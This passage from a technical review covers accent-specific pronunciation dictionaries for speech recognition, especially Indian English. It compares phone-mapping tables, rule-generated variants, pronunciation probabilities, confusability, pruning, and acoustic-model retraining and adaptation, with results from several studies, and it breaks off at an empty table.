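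Ignoring spelling probably matters more. CMUdict uses AH for most weak, unstressed vowels, whatever their spelling. Many Indian speakers give these vowels their full sound, guided by the letters, because Indian scripts show pronunciation much more directly than English spelling does. CMUdict lists "cited" as S AY T AH D, but Baby and colleagues note that a Hindi speaker would use EH in the second syllable. Replacing AH with EH everywhere would be no better, since "advocate" needs an O sound and "academy" an I sound:

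| Word | Standard phone | Letter | Hindi speakers' vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| cited | AH | E | EH, as in "egg" |
| academy | AH | E | i, as in "bit" |
| advocate | AH | O | o |
| Tibet | AH | I | i, as in "bit" |

IE-CPS converts every AH to "a". The model for "a" is therefore trained on several quite different vowels, which makes it less useful for recognising any of them.

Baby and colleagues dealt with this by writing rules for particular letters, positions in the syllable, and common beginnings and endings such as "auto-" and "-ness". The rules changed about 35% of the words in CMUdict, and those for endings alone changed nearly 20%. On average, listeners preferred the resulting speech to the original system's by 6 percentage points. This gain is modest and concerns synthetic speech, but it shows that a phone-by-phone table leaves out differences that Indian listeners notice.

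### Comparing ten Delhi speakers with CMUdict

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *On Construction of the ASR-oriented Indian English Pronunciation Dictionary*, started from recordings instead of a general table. They chose ten Hindi speakers who had grown up and studied in New Delhi and had not lived abroad for long. They divided more than five hours of the speakers' television interviews into 3,345 clips. For each word, they noted the American pronunciation and the speaker's own, then looked for regular differences.

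The researchers report 22 features, although their printed list has only 16 numbered items. Some are substitutions like those in IE-CPS, such as steady vowels in place of gliding ones. Others depend on context:

- Z becomes S unless it begins a syllable, so "raise" would sound like "race".
- Speakers tend to drop R after a vowel.
- P, T and K lose their puff of breath at the start of a word.
- Vowels in unstressed syllables keep their full sound.
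- The pronunciation of plural and past-tense endings depends on the sound before them.

These rules can describe pronunciations that a phone-by-phone table cannot. The two dictionaries also differ on V and W. Huang and colleagues replace V with the sound between V and W, but their printed list has no matching change for W, so "vine" and "wine" remain distinct. They keep ordinary labels for T and D, whereas Jain and colleagues use retroflex ones. This only renames the sounds, so it would not affect a recogniser trained from scratch on Indian speech.

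Huang and colleagues chose New Delhi because of its reputation for good English, reasoning that any accent found there probably exists across most of India. This is doubtful, because a feature that comes from Hindi may be missing from the English of a Tamil speaker, who may have other features that nobody in Delhi has. Jain and colleagues make a similar objection, although they wrongly describe the recogniser as built on ten speakers. The ten speakers supplied the rules, while the acoustic model was trained on about 120 hours of Indian television.

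The plan was for a dictionary with four word lists:

| List | Examples | State at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, adapted from CMUdict | above, although | Finished and tested |
| Indian words and names | Vellore, parathas, Rajya Sabha | Under construction |
| Acronyms | BJP, UP | Under construction |
| Word beginnings and endings | anti-, -ation | Under construction |

The last list was meant to help with words missing from the dictionary, which a recogniser could spell by identifying parts such as "anti-" or "-ation". Only the common-word list went into the recogniser, and in a small test the WER was 3.5 points lower than with CMUdict. The test didn't measure the effect of the other three lists, which might have helped more with Indian news, where names and acronyms are common.

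### Names, symbols and review

Indian names need separate treatment because the rules start from a standard pronunciation, which CMUdict lacks for most of these names. Baby and colleagues found that programs that predict pronunciations from English spelling fail on Indian names, and that no phone table can correct their output. They recommend first writing the name in an Indian script, then using a program for that script to produce the phones.

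Published lists can supply some of the other local words. Huang and colleagues mention a 1979 handbook with recommended Indian pronunciations for about 2,800 words. More recently, the Oxford English Dictionary added pronunciations for more than 800 Indian English entries, including "desh" (country) and "bindaas" (bold), according to ThePrint's *Indian English pronunciation guides added to Oxford Dictionary for 800 words*. Both lists are much smaller than CMUdict, so Huang and colleagues also planned to collect Indian words from forums and social media by looking for words missing from CMUdict.

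Every symbol in the new entries must appear in the phone set. Huang and colleagues' sample entries for "according" and "although" contain a vowel, written Q, that is missing from their printed list of phones. If the phone list in the working files also lacked it, the acoustic model would have no such vowel to train or score. A short program can check for missing symbols.

A linguist who specialises in Indian languages checked IE-CPS. Its table of 39 phones is quick to read, but its effects are easier to see in words. AA→ou looks reasonable beside the example "odd", and the problem appears only when someone converts "are" and "or". A list of all the words that the new dictionary makes identical, with the most common first, would be useful.

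Baby and colleagues had four Hindi speakers check Hindi spellings of their 2,000 English words against the way Hindi speakers pronounce them. The reviewers worked from text alone so that the one recorded speaker's voice would not influence them. This kind of review takes more work than checking a table, but it can catch errors caused by spelling.

### A maintained dictionary

The Montreal Forced Aligner has a downloadable dictionary for Indian English. The June 2026 version has 123,926 words and 64 phones, according to McAuliffe's *Model Card for english_mfa*. The dictionary is meant for forced alignment, and McAuliffe warns that the accompanying acoustic model cannot produce transcripts itself.

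Montreal Forced Aligner's *MFA IPA phone set* explains that the dictionary starts from a British one, with changes taken mostly from Wikipedia's page on Indian English pronunciation. Many of these changes are the same as in IE-CPS. T and D become retroflex, the first sounds of "think" and "then" become dental stops, V and W share a label, and the vowels of "face" and "goat" become long and steady. Words like "never" have two pronunciations, with and without a final R.

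Starting from a British dictionary avoids the trouble with "car" and "core". The sample entries in *English (India) MFA dictionary v3.1.0* (McAuliffe and Sonderegger, 2024) give "star" and "lords" different vowels and "path" the long British vowel. Like IE-CPS, the dictionary sometimes uses a J sound for Z, as in "these" and "homes".

Mechanical conversion can get local names wrong. The entry for "Radha" has a retroflex D, evidently because the general rule for English D was applied to it, but the Hindi name has a dental D with a puff of breath. The maintainer acknowledges being unfamiliar with many of the languages and dialects covered, and invites corrections.

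The acoustic model may have learned relatively little from Indian speakers. Its largest training source is 2,323 hours of volunteer recordings from Common Voice, which combine American, British, Nigerian and Indian English. The only collection labelled solely as Indian English is four hours of Pakistani English from seven people. McAuliffe expects the model to be biased towards American speech and recommends adapting it to the user's recordings when those differ from the varieties it was trained on.

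Users can add pronunciations made up only of phones already in the set. Montreal Forced Aligner's *MFA model versions* explains that, from version 3.4 of the software, users can select the Indian dictionary with a single setting and have the program generate pronunciations for missing words. The pronunciations it generates for Indian names need checking, because the program was trained on the same dictionary that contains the entry for "Radha".

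## Adding alternative pronunciations without creating confusion

Replacing an entry works well only if nearly all of the recogniser's users use the new pronunciation. The alternative is to keep the standard entry and add the accented pronunciation as a variant, so that the recogniser can match either. However, the new pronunciation may also match a different word.

### Every combination of rules

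Yarra and colleagues built their Indic English lexicon from a combined American and British dictionary. Their program links each word's letters to its phones, finds the rules that apply, and adds a variant for every combination of those rules.

Three of the rules apply to the British pronunciation of "paper", P EY P AH. In the table, "ee" stands for the long, steady vowel that many Indian speakers use in "day".

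| Rules applied | New pronunciation |
|---|---|
| Steady vowel | P ee P AH |
| P between vowels becomes B | P EY B AH |
| Final R pronounced | P EY P AH R |
| Steady vowel, B | P ee B AH |
| Steady vowel, final R | P ee P AH R |
| B, final R | P EY B AH R |
| All three | P ee B AH R |

A set of n rules can produce up to 2^n − 1 new pronunciations (every combination except using none), so five rules give up to 31 and ten give up to 1,023. The number is lower when some rules exclude each other. For example, one rule drops the W at the start of "waiter" and another changes it to a sound like "bh", so the two can't be combined.

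The program has no information about how often speakers use each combination, or whether anyone does. For example, Pal and colleagues found that the speakers the "bh" rule was meant to describe nearly always kept V. The program still adds a "bh" variant wherever the rule fits, and combines it with every other change that fits the same word.

The dictionary grew from 362,751 entries to 542,917, a surprisingly small increase given that the rules cover phones as common as F, V and the vowel in "day". Many of the new pronunciations may have duplicated existing ones, such as American entries that already had a final R, but Yarra and colleagues do not explain the total.

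### Testing the dictionary by forced alignment

The only test of the Indic English lexicon used forced alignment. Yarra and colleagues trained two acoustic models on Indian speech from their Indic TIMIT recordings, one with the original dictionary and the other with the expanded dictionary. They used each model to label the phones in 706 test recordings and compared the labels with those of their linguists. The expanded dictionary reduced the phone error rate from 32.49% to 28.79%, or by about one-ninth.

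This shows that the expanded dictionary produces better phone labels, which is useful for studying accents or teaching pronunciation, but not that a recogniser would get more words right. A bad variant does little harm in forced alignment, because the software is given the word and can choose another of its pronunciations. In recognition, the variant competes with every other word in the dictionary, and the recogniser can select it when the speaker said something else.

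The same paper gives no word error rate (WER) for the expanded dictionary. It reports a fall in WER from 93.41% to 15.02%, but in a different experiment, which compared an acoustic model trained on American recordings with one trained on Indian recordings, both using the original dictionary.

### Giving each pronunciation a probability

One way to limit the harm from a rare variant is to give it a low probability. Lu, Ghoshal and Renals (2013), in *Acoustic Data-Driven Pronunciation Lexicon for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, set out the calculation for words with several pronunciations. The recogniser looks for the word sequence with the highest value of

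P(W) × Σ P(B | W) × p(O | B)

Here W is a possible sequence of words, B is one way of pronouncing it, and O is the recording. The language model still supplies P(W) and the acoustic model p(O | B). The dictionary's term, P(B | W), is now the probability that someone saying W will pronounce it as B. Σ means the recogniser adds up the results for all the pronunciations of W.

Suppose someone says "the rider was late". One of Yarra and colleagues' rules turns T between vowels into D, which gives "writer" a variant that sounds exactly like "rider". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the middle consonant in the recording fits D 20 times better than T, while "the writer was late" is five times more likely than "the rider was late" under the language model.

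| Dictionary | Score for "writer" | Score for "rider" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variant | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 20 = 20 | rider |
| D variant of "writer", no probabilities | 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 | 20 | writer |
| D variant of "writer", probability 0.1 | 5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 14.5 | 20 | rider |

The unweighted variant causes an error because it lets "writer" fit the sound as well as "rider" does, so the language model score determines which word is chosen. With a probability of 0.1, the variant no longer scores higher than "rider".

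The weighted variant can still help someone who says "writer" with a D. Suppose they say "the writer won a prize", and the language model gives this sentence 12 times the probability of the same sentence with "rider". Adding the variant raises the score for "writer" from 12 to 34.8, above the 20 for "rider", so the recognizer chooses the right word.

Lu and colleagues calculate the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words' pronunciations. This assumes that each word's pronunciation is independent of the others, which is unrealistic for accents. Someone who begins "thin" with T will probably begin "thick" with T too, but in this formula the pronunciation of the first word doesn't affect the probability of the second. If half of users say T and half say TH, each variant gets a probability of about 0.5, although almost nobody alternates between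 them. Choosing variants for each speaker or region would avoid this.

### Confusability

Confusability is the extent to which different words have the same or nearly the same pronunciations. For example, "writer" and "rider" become more confusable when the dictionary gives them a shared pronunciation. In *Modelling pronunciation variation with single-path and multi-path syllable models*, Hämäläinen, ten Bosch and Boves (2008) blame increased confusability for the limited success of adding variants to dictionaries.

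Two studies of conversational American speech, cited by Jurafsky and colleagues, found that adding variants indiscriminately raised the error rate substantially, even when those variants had improved the recognition of a particular utterance. A pronunciation that someone used in one sentence can cause errors in many others.

Lu and colleagues measured how extra pronunciations affected recognition of the Switchboard telephone conversations. They started with 5,000 words from a hand-written dictionary and had a program predict the rest from spelling. The word error rate was 42.1% with one predicted pronunciation per word and 47.0% with five, all equally weighted. Some predictions were very poor, including one that began "abilities" with an S, so this is a harsher test than adding variants from well-founded accent rules.

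Even good variants can increase errors when they lack probabilities. In *Pronunciation modeling for ASR*, Wester (2003) used a phone recogniser to transcribe training calls to an automated Dutch train-timetable service, then used decision trees to find the regular patterns. This gave an average of 4.9 pronunciations per word. With the resulting dictionary, the WER rose from 10.7% to 17.0% when the recogniser ignored the variants' probabilities, but fell to 9.9% when it used them.

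*Improving the performance of a Dutch CSR* (Kessens, Wester and Strik, 1999) reports more success with five optional rules for the same service. Four of the rules drop a sound, and the fifth inserts a weak vowel so that "Delft" sounds like "Delleft", much as some Hindi speakers say "feelum" for "film". The rules gave one word 16 pronunciations, but the average was only about two per word.

| Test | One pronunciation per word | Variants without probabilities | Variants with probabilities |
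|---|---|---|---|
| Wester | 10.7% | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | 42.1% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| Kessens and colleagues | 12.75% | 12.44% | 12.07% |

In two of the tests, the last column also includes the effect of other improvements. Lu and colleagues removed unlikely variants and retrained the acoustic model, and Kessens and colleagues retrained theirs. Even so, the gains over a single pronunciation are all less than 1 point. Unweighted variants made results 5 to 6 points worse in the tests by Wester and by Lu and colleagues, so adding variants carelessly can reduce accuracy by more than adding them carefully improves it.

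Kessens and colleagues explain that common words need particular care because, without probabilities for the variants, the recogniser treats a rare pronunciation of a common word as though it were common. When they added eight short variants of seven frequent Dutch words, such as "k" for "ik" (I) and "t" for "het" (it or the), the WER rose from 12.75% to 13.00%, possibly because the recogniser recognised clicks on the line as words. An accent rule that shortens "the" or "and" could easily have the same effect in English.

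### Estimating probabilities from recordings

Forced alignment provides a simple way to estimate the probabilities. The developer runs it on transcribed speech and counts how often the software chooses each pronunciation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Pronunciation and Silence Probability Modeling for ASR*, use the formula

P(p | w) = (C(w, p) + 1) / (C(w) + n)

C(w, p) is the number of times the software chose pronunciation p for word w, C(w) is the number of times the word occurred, and n is the number of pronunciations listed for w. Adding 1 to each count keeps a variant that was never chosen from having zero probability. If "writer" occurs 48 times and the software chooses the D variant four times, that variant's probability is 5/50, or 0.1.

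These probabilities put words with several pronunciations at a disadvantage. "Read" can sound like "reed" or "red". If each pronunciation has a probability of 0.5, the past tense starts with half the score of the colour "red", which has one pronunciation. Chen and colleagues therefore divide all of a word's probabilities by the largest, so its most common pronunciation gets a weight of 1. For "writer", the weights become 1 for T and about 0.11 for D.

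They tested this on ten sets of recordings from four collections of American and other English speech. The WER fell in eight sets, usually by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and stayed the same in two. The gains were small partly because only 2% to 7% of the words in the dictionaries had more than one pronunciation. An accent dictionary with many more variants would depend more on good probabilities.

Estimating how likely speakers are to pause before and after each word sometimes helped more. On one set of telephone conversations, pronunciation probabilities reduced the WER from 13.7% to 13.6%, and adding pause probabilities reduced it to 13.1%. Montreal Forced Aligner's *Probabilistic lexicons* page describes how the software uses Chen and colleagues' method for pauses.

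The counting formula works poorly for rare words. A word that never occurs in the recordings has no counts, so all its pronunciations get equal probabilities. Scaling then gives each pronunciation a weight of 1, which has the same effect as using no probabilities. Most words in a large dictionary are rare, and a rule-based program can give each of them several variants.

Developers can avoid this by estimating a probability for each rule instead of for each word. If speakers turn T into D in 10% of the places where they could, that figure can apply to "writer", "waiter" and words that nobody said in the recordings. Hazen, Hetherington and colleagues tested this on an American telephone weather service in *Pronunciation Modeling Using a Finite-State Transducer Representation*.

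| Rules | WER without rule probabilities | WER with rule probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pronunciations only | 19.2% | |
| Rules that mainly insert or delete sounds | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Full set of nearly 200 rules | 19.0% | 18.6% |

Probabilities improved results for the full set of rules, but the smaller set without them did better still. The extra rules in the full set mostly described slight changes in American sounds, such as a vowel made further forward in the mouth. The result is a reason to select rules before estimating probabilities, but not to leave out an accent rule that replaces TH with T, which is a different kind of change.

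### Removing variants that do not help

The simplest pruning method removes variants with a low probability. Lu and colleagues removed those below 0.1, which left about 1.2 pronunciations per word in their training recordings. "Abilities" went from five pronunciations to one, while "instance" kept two, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. A lower threshold kept more variants without reducing the WER.

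They then used the better pronunciations to retrain the program that predicts pronunciations from spelling. Two more rounds reduced the WER from 41.7% to 39.5%. The full hand-written dictionary was still better, at 37.2%.

Pruning by count removes pronunciation variants that often match other words. Wester's program force-aligns the training recordings, then checks which dictionary entries match any part of the resulting phone sequence. For example, the phones in the Dutch phrase "wil de" ("want the") also match "wilde" ("wanted" or "wild"). Each time a variant matches part of another word or phrase this way, its count goes up by one. Wester removed variants with counts of 100 or more, but always kept the standard pronunciation.

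Pruning worked well on the unedited output of the phone recogniser, which had given each word an average of 17.7 pronunciations. It reduced the average to 12.9 and the word error rate from 10.9% to 10.1%, below the 10.7% for one pronunciation per word. It did not help the dictionaries made with rules or decision trees, which had already excluded most of the strange pronunciations.

Wester also calculated an overall confusability score, the average number of matching words for each phone in the recordings. It was 1.5 for the standard dictionary and 65.9 for the phone recogniser's dictionary, but their WERs differed by only 0.2 points. The score does not account for the language model, which can rule out most of the matching words, or for words that sound similar without matching exactly. Fosler-Lussier, Amdal and Kuo (2002), in *On the Road to Improved Lexical Confusability Metrics*, proposed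 another way to find confusable words and evaluated it by how well it predicted a recogniser's actual errors. Such measures are most useful for identifying suspect words to check, since a low score does not guarantee a low WER.

Low probability can also be a poor reason to remove a variant. Zhang, Manohar and colleagues (2017), in *Acoustic data-driven lexicon learning based on a greedy pronunciation selection framework*, give two examples from recorded talks:

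| Written word | Less common pronunciation | Probability | Loss of fit per utterance if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine | M IH SH IY N | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| us | Y UW EH S (the abbreviation "US") | 0.008 | 0.034 |

Pruning by probability would remove "US" before the second version of "machine". But the two versions of "machine" differ by one weak vowel, so either can replace the other. "Us" and "US" sound nothing alike, so without a separate entry for "US", the dictionary fits recordings of the abbreviation very badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much worse the dictionary would fit the recordings without each variant, remove the least useful one, and repeat until all the remaining variants are worth keeping.

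They tested this on audiobooks with an older type of acoustic model, starting from only 2,000 hand-written entries. Pruning by probability left 5.43 pronunciations per word and a WER of 12.24%. Their method left 1.59 per word and a WER of 12.06%. The gain in accuracy is small, but the dictionary is less than a third of the size, which also makes recognition faster. For accents, this kind of pruning should keep a variant of "thin" that starts with T if many speakers clearly say it that way, and remove a variant that differs only by a slight change in a weak vowel.

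### How many variants to allow

Wester cites two studies in which dictionaries with more than about 2.5 pronunciations per word did worse than dictionaries with one. This is a useful warning but not a general limit, since Wester's own dictionary had 4.9 per word and reduced the WER when the recogniser used probabilities. An average can also hide a few words with many variants, so a limit for each word is safer. For "paper", a developer might keep only the standard pronunciation and the one or two that Indian speakers use most.

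Limiting the number of rules is hard because rules interact. When Kessens, Wester and Strik tested their five Dutch rules separately, the effects added up to a WER increase of 0.02 points, but using all five together reduced WER by 0.31 points. Kessens, Strik and Cucchiarini later found in *Modeling pronunciation variation for ASR* (2002) that the rules that corrected the most errors also tended to cause the most new ones. Removing every rule that causes errors would therefore remove many of the useful ones.

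The overall word error rate (WER) hides most of the changes that added pronunciations make to a recogniser's output. Kessens, Wester and Strik (1999) compared the original recogniser with their best version, which added pronunciation variants and treated some common phrases as single words. Out of 6,267 utterances, 267 changed from wrong to right and 183 from right to wrong. Another 474 stayed wrong but with different errors. The net improvement was only 84 utterances, though the output changed for 924. A developer adding accent variants should check which speakers' utterances improved and which got worse, since the same dictionary could help one accent and harm another.

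The problem is greater when one dictionary has to serve several accents. *Joint Pronunciation Modelling of Non-Native Speakers Using Data-Driven Methods* (2000) combined rules from speakers with different first languages and pruned them by how well they fitted the recordings, to avoid making the shared dictionary too confusable.

Gains may also be smaller in a better recogniser. Kessens, Wester and Strik's rules reduced the WER from 12.75% to 12.07%, a statistically significant improvement. When Wester repeated the experiment with better sound measurements, the same rules reduced the WER only from 10.4% to 10.1%, which was not significant. Wester suggests that the improved acoustic modelling had already corrected some of the errors that the variants corrected in the first experiment.

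A recent test with a neural hybrid recogniser found almost no effect from extra variants. Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, trained the recogniser on 250 hours of English with one pronunciation per word. Adding a moderate number of computer-generated variants after training reduced the errors from 15,913 to 15,888. Only about 0.3% of the spoken words received a second generated pronunciation, so there was little room for improvement. But a second model, trained with the variants already in CMUdict, made 16,177 errors. Rossenbach and colleagues suspect that having several pronunciations to choose from made it harder for the acoustic model to learn which sounds belonged to which phones.

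## What retraining the acoustic model already achieves

Developers can put a new dictionary into a recogniser whose acoustic model learned from speakers with another accent, or they can retrain the acoustic model on speakers with the target accent and use the new dictionary to label the recordings. The effects can be very different. Kamper and colleagues found that an American dictionary did far less harm to their South African recogniser when they retrained the acoustic model with it. Without retraining, putting a South African dictionary into their American recogniser did even more damage, raising its word error rate (WER) on American news from 30.9% to 47.8%.

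A retrained acoustic model learns the accent from the recordings, which leaves less for the dictionary to correct. Without retraining, the dictionary is the only part of the recogniser that reflects the accent.

### Why new names for phones change nothing

Suppose a dictionary has three words, and a developer trains an acoustic model from scratch on 100 recordings of each. The table shows the original entries and three ways of changing them. The renamed version uses labels from IE-CPS, the Indian English phone set.

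| Word | Original | Renamed | TH merged into T | Only "thin" changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | T IH N | tx i n | T IH N | T IH N |
| thin | TH IH N | th i n | T IH N | T IH N |
| thick | TH IH K | th i k | T IH K | TH IH K |

With the original dictionary, the model of T learns from 100 recordings (of "tin") and the model of TH from 200 (of "thin" and "thick"). With the renamed one, tx learns from the same 100 recordings and th from the same 200. The training program makes no use of how a label is spelled, so it produces the same models under different names. If r(Q) is the renamed version of a phone sequence Q, then for any recording X

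P(X | r(Q)) = P(X | Q)

The probabilities in the dictionary and the language model also stay the same, so every possible sentence gets the same score as before and the recogniser makes the same errors.

The other two changes do affect training. After the merger, the model learns T from all 300 recordings, and "thin" and "tin" have identical pronunciations in the dictionary. When only "thin" changes, the model learns T from 200 recordings and TH from the 100 recordings of "thick". Splits and added variants can also affect training, because they let the training program choose between labels for the same word.

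The argument depends on four conditions:

- The developer trains the acoustic model from scratch.
- Each old label gets one new label, no two share one, and the change applies to every entry.
- Nothing else in the system depends on the old labels. Software that groups similar triphones (phones modelled together with their neighbours) often uses lists of vowels, stops and so on, which need the new names too.
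- The recordings include no other language that shares some of the new labels.

Neural networks usually start training from random values, so two runs with the same dictionary can give slightly different results. A very small change in WER after a renaming may therefore be due to chance.

Some context-dependent substitutions are close to renamings. If speakers turn every T between vowels into D, retraining fits the triphone models for T between vowels to D sounds. The dictionary entry for "writer" can keep its T, and the recogniser will still match a D there.

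Retraining does not fully correct for accent differences that affect only particular words. Many people in southern England pronounce "pass" and "parse" identically, so a southern dictionary can list both as P AA S. Most northerners use a short vowel in "pass" and a long one in "parse". If a developer trains on northern speech with the southern dictionary, the same triphones have to represent both vowels, and the recogniser cannot use the vowel to tell the words apart. The developer can solve this by giving "pass" a new dictionary entry, but not by adding more northern recordings.

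### What triphones learned from conversation

Jurafsky and colleagues also used their 2,780 telephone utterances to study which differences triphones can learn without a new dictionary. They sorted most of the utterances into three groups, according to whether the standard or the hand-labelled pronunciations fitted better before and after training on Switchboard:

| | Standard fitted better both times | Standard fitted better only after training | Hand-labelled fitted better both times |
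|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 750 | 807 | 1,047 |
| Phones that differed from the standard | 27% | 29% | 34% |
| Phones substituted, apart from weakened vowels | 7.7% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Vowels weakened | 6.3% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Syllables deleted | 2.6% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Average training examples per triphone | 179 | 142 | 128 |

The last two groups show what training could and could not fix. Weakened vowels were slightly more common in the utterances that switched to the standard pronunciation than in the last group, which suggests that triphones can learn them. Substitutions were about equally common in both groups, but deleted syllables were only about half as common in the utterances that switched.

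Jurafsky and colleagues conclude that triphones can learn substitutions and weakened vowels but have trouble with missing syllables. One speaker reduced "variety" from four syllables to two, roughly "vry-dee". A triphone can learn that the T in this word sounds like a D, but the recogniser still has to match the missing vowels to some part of the recording.

The differences between the groups are small, and the paper does not test whether they are statistically significant. The utterances that switched also had more training examples per triphone, which may partly explain why they switched.

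The experiment was about casual American speech, not accents. Many substitutions in casual speech come from neighbouring sounds, and triphones are designed to capture that kind of variation. An accent can also change a phone everywhere it occurs, which should be easy to learn from accented recordings, or only in particular words, which is harder to learn. If the result for missing syllables carries over to accents, a dictionary for a retrained recogniser should mainly cover added and dropped sounds, which IE-CPS leaves out.

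### More accurate labels without fewer errors

A better dictionary should also give the acoustic model more accurate labels to learn from. *Pronunciation Modeling by Sharing Gaussian Densities Across Phonetic Models* (Saraclar, Nock and Khudanpur, 1999) relabelled 60 hours of Switchboard with predicted pronunciations to test whether this reduces recognition errors. On a sample that linguists had labelled by hand, the share of phone labels that differed from theirs fell from 28.3% to 26.1%. Retraining on the new labels left the WER unchanged at 38.9%.

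They then trained a simple model on 3.5 hours of hand-labelled speech and used it to relabel the whole collection. The new labels were probably much more accurate, since the simple model reduced disagreement with the linguists from 33.6% to 26.6% on separate test recordings. But the recogniser trained on the new labels had a WER of 41.3%, 2.4 points worse.

On the 451 test utterances with hand labels, this recogniser got fewer phones wrong than the earlier one (43.2% against 47.7%) but more words wrong (50.1% against 48.7%). Saraclar and colleagues attribute the extra word errors to confusability, because their method allowed many pronunciations for each word.

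They put the variation into the acoustic model and left the dictionary unchanged. If speakers sometimes say D where the dictionary lists T, the model of T can use sound patterns from the model of D, so that a D-like sound also scores fairly well as T.

| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| Standard dictionary and acoustic model | 39.4% |
| Predicted pronunciation variants | 38.9% |
| Sound patterns shared between phones | 38.8% |
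| Shared patterns, plus patterns learned from the hand-labelled speech | 37.7% |

The last version had nearly twice as many parameters as the standard model, but size alone does not explain the improvement, because a standard model with twice as many sound patterns had a word error rate of 39.7%.

Hain (2002), in *Implicit pronunciation modelling in ASR*, went further and reduced the dictionary to one pronunciation per word. The WER was similar or lower on newspaper sentences and Switchboard. Neither study involved accents, but both found that an acoustic model can learn much of the variation that developers might otherwise write into a dictionary.

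### How MLLR adapts an acoustic model

Retraining an acoustic model from scratch takes many hours of accented speech. Developers who have less can adapt an existing model. One widely used method is maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), which Leggetter and Woodland (1994) presented in *Speaker Adaptation of HMMs Using Linear Regression*.

Acoustic models of that period described sounds with Gaussians, bell-shaped curves centred on typical measurements of each sound. Saraclar and colleagues' standard model had about 80,000 of them. Twenty sentences from a new speaker provide examples for only a small fraction, so adjusting each Gaussian separately would leave most of them unchanged. MLLR instead groups similar sounds and moves all the centres in a group with one formula, which the University of Edinburgh's *Speaker Adaptation* lecture gives as

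μ̂ = Aμ + b

Here μ is the old centre and μ̂ the new one. The software computes the matrix A and the shift b that make the speaker's recorded sentences as probable as possible.

Here is an invented example with a single measurement, so that A is just a number:

| Vowel | Old centre | Speaker's average | New centre, with A = 1.05 and b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit | 400 | 430 | 430 |
| bet | 600 | 640 | 640 |
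| bat | 800 | No examples | 850 |

The first two vowels determine the formula, which also moves the vowel of "bat", although the speaker has not said any words containing that vowel.

MLLR works well for consistent shifts in sound. It is less suitable for a speaker who alternates between two phones, because a centre halfway between them fits neither. A dictionary can handle that case by listing both pronunciations with probabilities, so one might expect the two methods to complement each other.

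### Shanghai speakers and a Beijing recogniser

In 2000, Huang, Chang and colleagues at Microsoft tested both methods on accented Mandarin in *Accent Modeling Based on Pronunciation Dictionary Adaptation*. They started with an acoustic model trained on speech from 250 Beijing men. They ran it without a language model on 2,000 sentences spoken by Shanghai men and compared the output with the correct syllables. After discarding rare and unlikely substitutions, they added the remaining 37 to the dictionary as weighted variants. For example, the Shanghai speakers seemed to say "si" for "shi" 17% of the time and "shen" for "sheng" 40% of the time.

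The test used 20 utterances from each of ten other Shanghai men. For MLLR, each of them also recorded 30 sentences. The table gives the percentage of syllables that the recogniser got wrong:

| Acoustic model trained on | Standard dictionary | Adapted dictionary | MLLR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing speakers | 23.2% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Beijing and Shanghai speakers | 16.6% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
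| Shanghai speakers | 14.0% | 13.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

With the Beijing model, the adapted dictionary reduced errors by 13.9%, MLLR by 24.1%, and both together by 28.4%. If the two methods had corrected entirely different errors, the combined reduction would have been 38%. The dictionary lowered the error rate by 3.2 percentage points when used alone but by only 1 point after MLLR, about a third as much.

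Some overlap is to be expected. If a speaker nearly always says "si" for "shi", MLLR can move that speaker's "sh" towards "s", which corrects many of the same errors as the new dictionary entries. The dictionary's remaining one-point benefit may come from speakers who alternate between the two sounds. With 180 sentences per speaker for MLLR, that benefit fell to 0.7 points.

Training on Shanghai speakers helped more than any combination of the two methods. With the standard dictionary, it reduced the error rate from 23.2% to 14.0%. Adding the adapted dictionary reduced it by only another 0.2 points, or about seven syllables in the whole test. A separate dictation test used a simpler adapted dictionary without probabilities. The Shanghai model's character error rate was 18.4% with that dictionary and 18.3% with the standard one.

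In a later paper, *Accent Issues in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2004), Huang, Chen and Chang call the benefit of dictionary adaptation and MLLR "marginal" once the acoustic model has been trained on the accent. They also found that matching the speaker's accent could matter more than the amount of training speech. For speakers from Guangdong, a model trained on 110 hours of local speech got 21.8% of characters wrong, while one trained on 660 hours from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong got 28.0% wrong.

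### When accented recordings are scarce

Few accents have 110 hours of transcribed recordings, and an adapted dictionary seems to help more when recordings are scarce. Humphries and Woodland studied accents with too little recorded speech to build a new recogniser, so an existing one had to be retrained. Retraining alone reduced the WER by 20%, and using an accent-specific dictionary during retraining reduced it by a further 15%. If the second figure applies to the errors that remained, a WER of 30% would fall to 24% with retraining alone and to 20.4% with the dictionary as well.

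This extra benefit is much larger than in the Shanghai test, where the dictionary removed 5.7% of the errors that remained after MLLR. One likely reason is that Humphries and Woodland used the new dictionary during retraining. The labels are no longer arbitrary at that stage, because the existing model has already learned a sound for each one. When a developer retrains a southern English model on a few hours of northern speech, a northern dictionary assigns the short vowel of "bath" to AE, so AA keeps its long vowel.

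The South African tests give a rough idea of how much local speech retraining requires. Kamper and colleagues trained an acoustic model on 130 hours of American news and used it with a South African dictionary and language model, which gave a WER of 45.1% on South African news. Adding 17 hours of South African recordings, and then adapting the model to them, reduced this to 24.3%. A model trained only on the 17 hours did almost as well, at 24.6%. Most of the improvement came from the first ten hours or so. These recordings were mostly clear broadcast speech, and several newsreaders appeared in both the training and the test, so recognizing conversation between speakers who are not in the training data would probably require more.

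Bouselmi, Fohr and Illina (2007), in *Combined Acoustic and Pronunciation Modelling for Non-Native Speech Recognition*, used much less data. They recorded 81 French, Greek, Italian and Spanish speakers, each reading 100 English commands for an aircraft voice-control system. Like Saraclar and colleagues, they added pronunciation variants inside the phone models and did not change the dictionary. For example, the model of the first sound in "cheese" also accepted a T followed by an S for Greek speakers.

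In the harder of their two tests, the recogniser could output any sequence of the system's 134 words:

| Method | WER | WER after also adapting to each speaker |
|---|---|---|
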